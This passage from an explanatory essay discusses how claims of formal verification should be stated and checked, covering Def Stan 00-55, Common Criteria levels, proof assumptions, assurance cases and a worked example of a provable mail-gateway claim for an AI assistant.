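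Tolmach and Klaus also recommend running a model and the real program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This cannot prove that the two agree, but it would soon have shown that Claude's description of Etcd did not describe the real program. Planted bugs, trials against independent software and comparisons like this all reduce how much people have to judge by reading. Someone still has to read the rest, and for FrodoKEM that would have meant comparing a few lines with the standard, which is far less work than checking the proof.

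Most of the people making these arguments have something to sell. Tolmach and Klaus work at Runtime Verification, which offers the expertise in specifications that they describe as scarce. Theorem is developing ways to generate specifications automatically. *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, from Galois, another verification company, says AI can automate "the most difficult and time-consuming parts" of the work, meaning the proofs. Anthropic and Google sell the models that write them. The secunet study is a useful check on all these claims because its author plainly wanted the method to succeed but still reported that the main task left was human review of the specification.

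By making proofs easier to write, AI may also make the word "verified" less informative. When a proof took years, buyers could assume that its writers had chosen a theorem worth the effort, because their reputations depended on that choice. Keles guesses that AI has increased the volume of supposedly verified software perhaps a thousandfold. Few of the theorems proved about this software will get the scrutiny that seL4's or CompCert's did, and a trivial theorem now takes almost no effort to prove.

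AI-written proofs would therefore save more work on some proposals to prove AI safe than on others. Verifying the software that confines an AI could take much less work, and the specification for much of that software can be derived from existing standards, older programs or tests. No such sources exist for specifying that an AI's advice must not harm anyone.

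## What must a claim of proof state before others can rely on it?

People who cannot read a proof can still rely on it if its authors state what they proved, which version of the product the proof covers, what it assumes and how an outsider can check it. They also need a reason from outside the proof to believe the assumptions. Early standards concentrated on the form of the proof, while later standards and the auditors of 2026 paid more attention to what was proved and when the result applies.

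Outside evaluation exists because a system's makers and the people who depend on it have different interests. *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of a security textbook, points out that one party often pays for protection while another bears the risk of failure.

### Defence Standard 00-55

In 1986 a British government advisory council called for mathematical proof of any computer system whose failure could cause more than ten deaths. The Ministry of Defence was already working on a standard for safety-critical software. In April 1989 a minister told Parliament that consultation would determine how far formal methods would be compulsory, according to Hansard (1989). *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* attributes the controversy over the draft that followed largely to the central role the draft gave formal methods. Supporters hoped proof would give software "the same degree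 of certainty as a mathematical proof", as the survey *Formal Methods* put it. Opponents thought proof was too expensive. Few people outside universities and the American security community had tried to verify whole programs.

The ministry issued the standard in interim form on 5 April 1991, less than three months after Charter Technologies had sued it over VIPER. The standard defined two kinds of argument, which MacKenzie quotes:

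- A formal proof is a sequence of logical formulas in which each one either follows from earlier formulas or is an instance of an axiom.
- A rigorous argument is like the mathematical arguments in scientific journals, which other experts review.

The ministry wanted formal proofs for the most critical programs and called a rigorous argument "no substitute" for one. But it accepted rigorous arguments at a lower level of assurance, because formal proofs take so much of skilled people's time. It also included a procedure for granting exceptions. By these definitions, the last step of the second VIPER proof would not have counted as formal, because the designers checked it by reading.

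The definitions specified the form of a proof but did not require it to prove anything useful. The empty theorem about SP1's SLTI instruction, for example, would have met the definition of a formal proof. The standard, the Ministry of Defence's *Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment* (1991), also covered only the development of software, not the safety of the whole system.

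MacKenzie predicted that once people agreed on the form of proofs, they would go to court over the rules of logic. They might contest the law of the excluded middle, for example, which says that every statement is either true or false. Some mathematicians reject that law. In the disputes over libcrux and SP1, though, nobody objected to the logic.

SHOLIS, a system that advises a ship's crew on whether helicopter operations are safe, was the first project to attempt everything in the standard. Chapman's *Industrial Experience with SPARK* reports that about eight engineers built it in 1996 and 1997. They proved that the software, about 14,000 statements long, was free of the run-time errors defined by its programming language, and that the safety-critical code also met its specification. The proofs involved about 9,000 proof obligations. Chapman reports that proof found faults more cheaply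 than testing did, which is the kind of evidence De Millo and colleagues had asked for in 1979. But this evidence comes from a single project, and Chapman's employer both built SHOLIS and supplied the verification tools.

The Ministry of Defence later moved away from prescribing proof. The second issue of its standard 00-55, *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997), came with guidance on preparing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. In 2005 the ministry declared 00-55 obsolete. A companion standard, 00-56, let suppliers choose their own methods as long as they could justify the result. *An overview of the SOBP for software* reports that a later issue of 00-56 required a structured argument, supported by diverse evidence, that a system is safe for a defined purpose in a defined environment.

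This freedom had a drawback. Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, explains that the ministry had expected 00-56 to guide suppliers of safety-related software, but that useful guidance was hard to find. The obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded standards, so the ministry decided to bring it back. It had a new interim issue by June 2015, according to *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015), a bulletin from DE&S, the ministry's procurement arm. Suppliers apparently wanted to know what evidence would be enough, even if they disliked being told to produce proofs.

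### What the highest Common Criteria level certifies

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven levels of assurance. The highest, EAL7, is titled "Formally verified design and tested", so the word "verified" applies to the design. Young's *Common Criteria Evaluations* explains that an evaluation looks separately at a product's requirements, functional specification, high-level design, low-level design and implementation. EAL7 requires formal methods for the more abstract of these and accepts testing and less formal evidence for the code. seL4 goes further because it has proofs about its C code.

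A product's Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) indicates how thoroughly evaluators examined it, not how much protection it offers. Each product has a Security Target, a document that lists the protections the evaluators examined. TechTarget's *Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL)* (2014) warns that a product with a higher level is not necessarily more secure. Suppose one device has an EAL7 certificate, but its Security Target covers only the one-way flow of data between two networks. Another has an EAL4 certificate, and its Security Target covers passwords and encryption. A buyer worried about stolen passwords learns nothing useful from the first certificate.

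The higher levels have also been hard to reach with existing products. EURO-MILS's *Technical Analysis of Available Assurance Techniques* describes EAL4, which requires no formal proof, as the highest level that developers can probably afford to apply to an existing product line. AI may change this, since Claude has proved theorems about more than a hundred libraries that nobody had designed for proof.

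### The fine print of a security proof

Murray and van Oorschot compare the assumptions of a security proof to the fine print of an insurance policy. Customers who never read the fine print may find that they aren't covered. The word "secure" adds to the confusion because most people take it to mean that a system withstands every possible attack, while researchers usually prove that it withstands attackers with specified abilities. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week's work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

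Murray and van Oorschot distinguish three kinds of assumption, which differ in who can do something about them:

- Environmental assumptions concern settings that users control. seL4's confidentiality proof, for example, requires them to switch off the interrupts that devices send to programs.
- Attacker assumptions limit what an attacker can do. Verifiers may be tempted to make a proof succeed by assuming a weaker attacker.
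- Domain hypotheses concern facts that nobody involved controls, such as whether the hardware works as its manual describes.

The confidentiality theorem does not apply at all for a user who needs those interrupts. A weaker theorem covering only memory may well be true, but nobody had proved it when Murray and van Oorschot wrote.

A claim of proof must name the exact version of the design it covers, because sometimes nobody runs that version, and a buyer could not otherwise tell. In 2018 two cryptographers, Dowling and Paterson, published a proof about WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections. They had added a message to the protocol to make the analysis easier, so their theorem did not cover the original version that people used. Murray and van Oorschot call this a "dangling proof".

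The stated limits of a proof can also point to real faults. The seL4 team warned that its confidentiality proof might miss a leak through parts of a processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such a leak on the type of ARM processor that the proof covered. The kernel failed to clear a small piece of processor state when it switched between programs, so one program could have used that state to signal to another. The team then used a more detailed model of the processor to search for similar leaks.

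Murray and van Oorschot leave open how much a proof is worth once one of its assumptions fails. There is probably no general answer, but developers can help by stating which theorems depend on which assumptions, as seL4's developers do.

### Recommendations from the two audits

Based on the audits of SP1 and libcrux, Gunton recommends proving a few theorems about the whole system, because readers find it hard to work out what dozens of separate theorems prove together. Proving a theorem about the whole system would also test the smaller theorems used in the proof. Anyone who tried to use the SLTI theorem in a proof about whole programs would have found that its assumptions could not all be true.

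Gunton also wants developers to record the exact versions of everything involved. Succinct named the versions of Lean and its mathematical library but not those of SP1 or the RISC-V specification. Without the last two, customers cannot tell whether the theorems cover the program they are about to install.

Developers should list and explain their axioms. One of SP1's four axioms states that an optional memory protection feature is off. This is a condition on how people use the product, even though it looks like mathematics. If a customer turns the feature on, the axiom is false and the theorems no longer apply.

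Kobeissi and Gunton both favour rerunning proofs automatically when the code changes. Chapman proposed much the same thing about 25 years earlier, calling it "regression proof", after working out that newer computers could repeat all of SHOLIS's proofs overnight. Automatic reruns would have caught the unchecked modules in libcrux only if they had included the modules that were slow to check.

Finally, Gunton recommends testing the claims and having both a newcomer to the project and an AI review them before any announcement. These checks take little work compared with writing the proofs, but they may not reveal a missing requirement.

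### Assurance cases

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power deal with missing requirements by looking beyond the software. They write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend this method to AI developers in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. They were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and the paper promotes their own version.

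A safety case starts with a claim, such as that an autopilot is safe for passenger flights. It divides this into smaller claims until each can be supported with evidence, and explains why the smaller claims together imply the larger one. A proof might support the claim that the software meets its specification. Flight tests, inspections and records of sensor failures would support others.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide safety engineering into eight steps:

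1. Describe the environment.
2. State what the system should do.
3. Look for hazards.
4. Write safety requirements.
5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the system meets its requirements.
8. Assemble the overall case.

Proof applies mainly to step 7. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure at that step, although the industry uses very little formal verification. They trace the accidents to step 5, and sometimes to the earlier steps it depends on. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger that the flight-control software could act on false readings from a single faulty sensor.

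This evidence suggests that more proofs would have done little to make aircraft safer. The same may not be true of AI, because aircraft engineers understand how their software works, and nobody understands a large neural network nearly as well. Bloomfield and Rushby think AI developers will have trouble with both step 5 and step 7. They find only steps 1, 4 and 7 in Dalrymple and colleagues' framework for guaranteed safe AI, though they acknowledge that the others may be implicit. The most worrying omission is the search for hazards, because that is how engineers discover missing requirements.

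The main criticism of assurance cases is that people can write them to confirm a conclusion they have already reached. A company that has decided to release a product can start from the claim that it is safe and collect evidence to support that claim. Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards of the method. They want writers to record specific doubts, which they call defeaters, and to answer each one or accept it openly as a remaining risk. They also recommend writing counter-cases, which are arguments that the system is unsafe.

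Another safeguard is to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that an AI assistant is safe or unsafe. After seeing some evidence, the reviewer should put the probability that it is safe at

*a* / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* is the probability of that evidence if the assistant is safe and *b* is its probability if the assistant is unsafe. A demonstration with 20 ordinary messages might go well with probability 0.99 if the assistant is safe and 0.95 if it is not. A success then raises the reviewer's confidence from 50 to only 51 per cent. If experts spend a week trying to extract secrets, they might fail with probability 0.9 against a safe assistant and 0.3 against an unsafe one. Their failure would raise the figure to 75 per cent.

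These safeguards work only if someone involved wants to find problems. A company writing its own case chooses which doubts to record and decides when it has answered them, so it also needs independent reviewers. Bloomfield and Rushby draw on long experience and do not compare cases written with and without defeaters.

Full cases are often too long for users to read. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore expect evaluators to write a short "sentencing statement" that summarizes why the system is safe, how confident people can be in that judgement, and where and how to use the system. This statement could also serve as the label that Murray and van Oorschot wanted for verified software.

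### A checklist and an AI assistant that sends e-mail

A claim of proof that followed all this advice would state:

1. what the theorem says in ordinary language, with definitions of any words that readers might understand differently;
2. which version of the product it covers, and which version of any outside standard;
3. which parts of the product have no proof;
4. what it assumes about settings, attackers and hardware, and who must keep each assumption true;
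5. which checker accepted the proof, which axioms it uses and whether any steps are missing;
6. how outsiders can rerun it, and whether the developers rerun it after every change;
7. who outside the project reviewed it, and which hazards it leaves to other evidence.

Suppose a company announces that its AI assistant, which reads customer records and writes messages for the staff, "provably never emails customer data to outsiders".

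"Customer data" is the hardest term to define. A program can search messages for names and account numbers, but it could miss a description such as "our client in Leeds who is behind on the rent", a record translated into French or a record put in a picture. No one has a formal definition that covers every way of conveying a fact. The company could instead count every message the assistant writes after opening the customer database as customer data. A program can enforce that rule, but the rule would not cover details that an employee pasted into a conversation. The safest course is to restrict all the assistant's messages. The theorem then needs no definition of customer data, but the assistant can no longer write to customers, so staff have to send those messages themselves.

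"Outsiders" are people, but mail software deals only with addresses. A contractor may have a company address, and a company mailing list may include a former employee. The theorem can refer to a list of approved addresses, but somebody has to keep that list accurate. The theorem must also cover the addresses the mail system delivers to, which are separate from the "To" line that readers see. A theorem about that line would miss blind copies.

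The proof should be about a small mail gateway, a program that checks each message before passing it on, because nobody can prove much about the assistant itself. This helps only if the assistant has no other way to send information out, such as a calendar invitation, a web form or a direct connection to another mail server. The company has to block these routes in its network settings, and the proof has to assume that it has done so. The proof does not cover what the main mail server does with a message afterwards.

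The company also has to say whether the proof covers the gateway's source code or its binary, and for which type of processor. It should state which version of the checker it used, list the axioms and confirm that the proof has no gaps. If an AI wrote the proof, a second, up-to-date checker should accept it too.

A claim that could be true would read something like this:

> Version 2.3 of our mail gateway, in the binary we supply for 64-bit ARM processors, passes on a message from the assistant only if every delivery address is on the approved list when the gateway checks it. Two independent checkers accept the proof, which has no missing steps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. We recheck the proof after every change, and anyone can check it using the published files. The proof assumes that the processor matches its published model, that the assistant can reach the network only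 through the gateway, and that only authorised administrators can change the list. It does not cover the mail server, other ways of sharing data, or whether the people on the list should see customer data. An outside firm reviewed the theorem and the assumptions before we published this statement.

This is less impressive than the original announcement, and it does not show by itself that customer data stays inside the company. An assurance case could connect the theorem to that conclusion. Its main claim would be that the assistant's e-mails do not carry customer data to outsiders. The theorem would support part of this claim, and network scans, staff records and an inspection of the mail server would support the rest. A useful defeater would be that an employee's mailbox might automatically forward messages to a private account.

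Bloomfield and Rushby mention a cautious way to combine the remaining doubts by assuming the worst case and adding them up. Suppose the company's reviewers estimate a 0.1 per cent chance of an error in the proof or its checkers, a 1 per cent chance of another route to the network, a 2 per cent chance of a wrong address on the list, and a 2 per cent chance of a forwarding mailbox. If these are the only ways the main claim can fail, the reviewers can be at least 94.9 per cent confident in it. A better proof could add at most 0.1 percentage points to that figure, while switching off automatic forwarding could add nearly 2.
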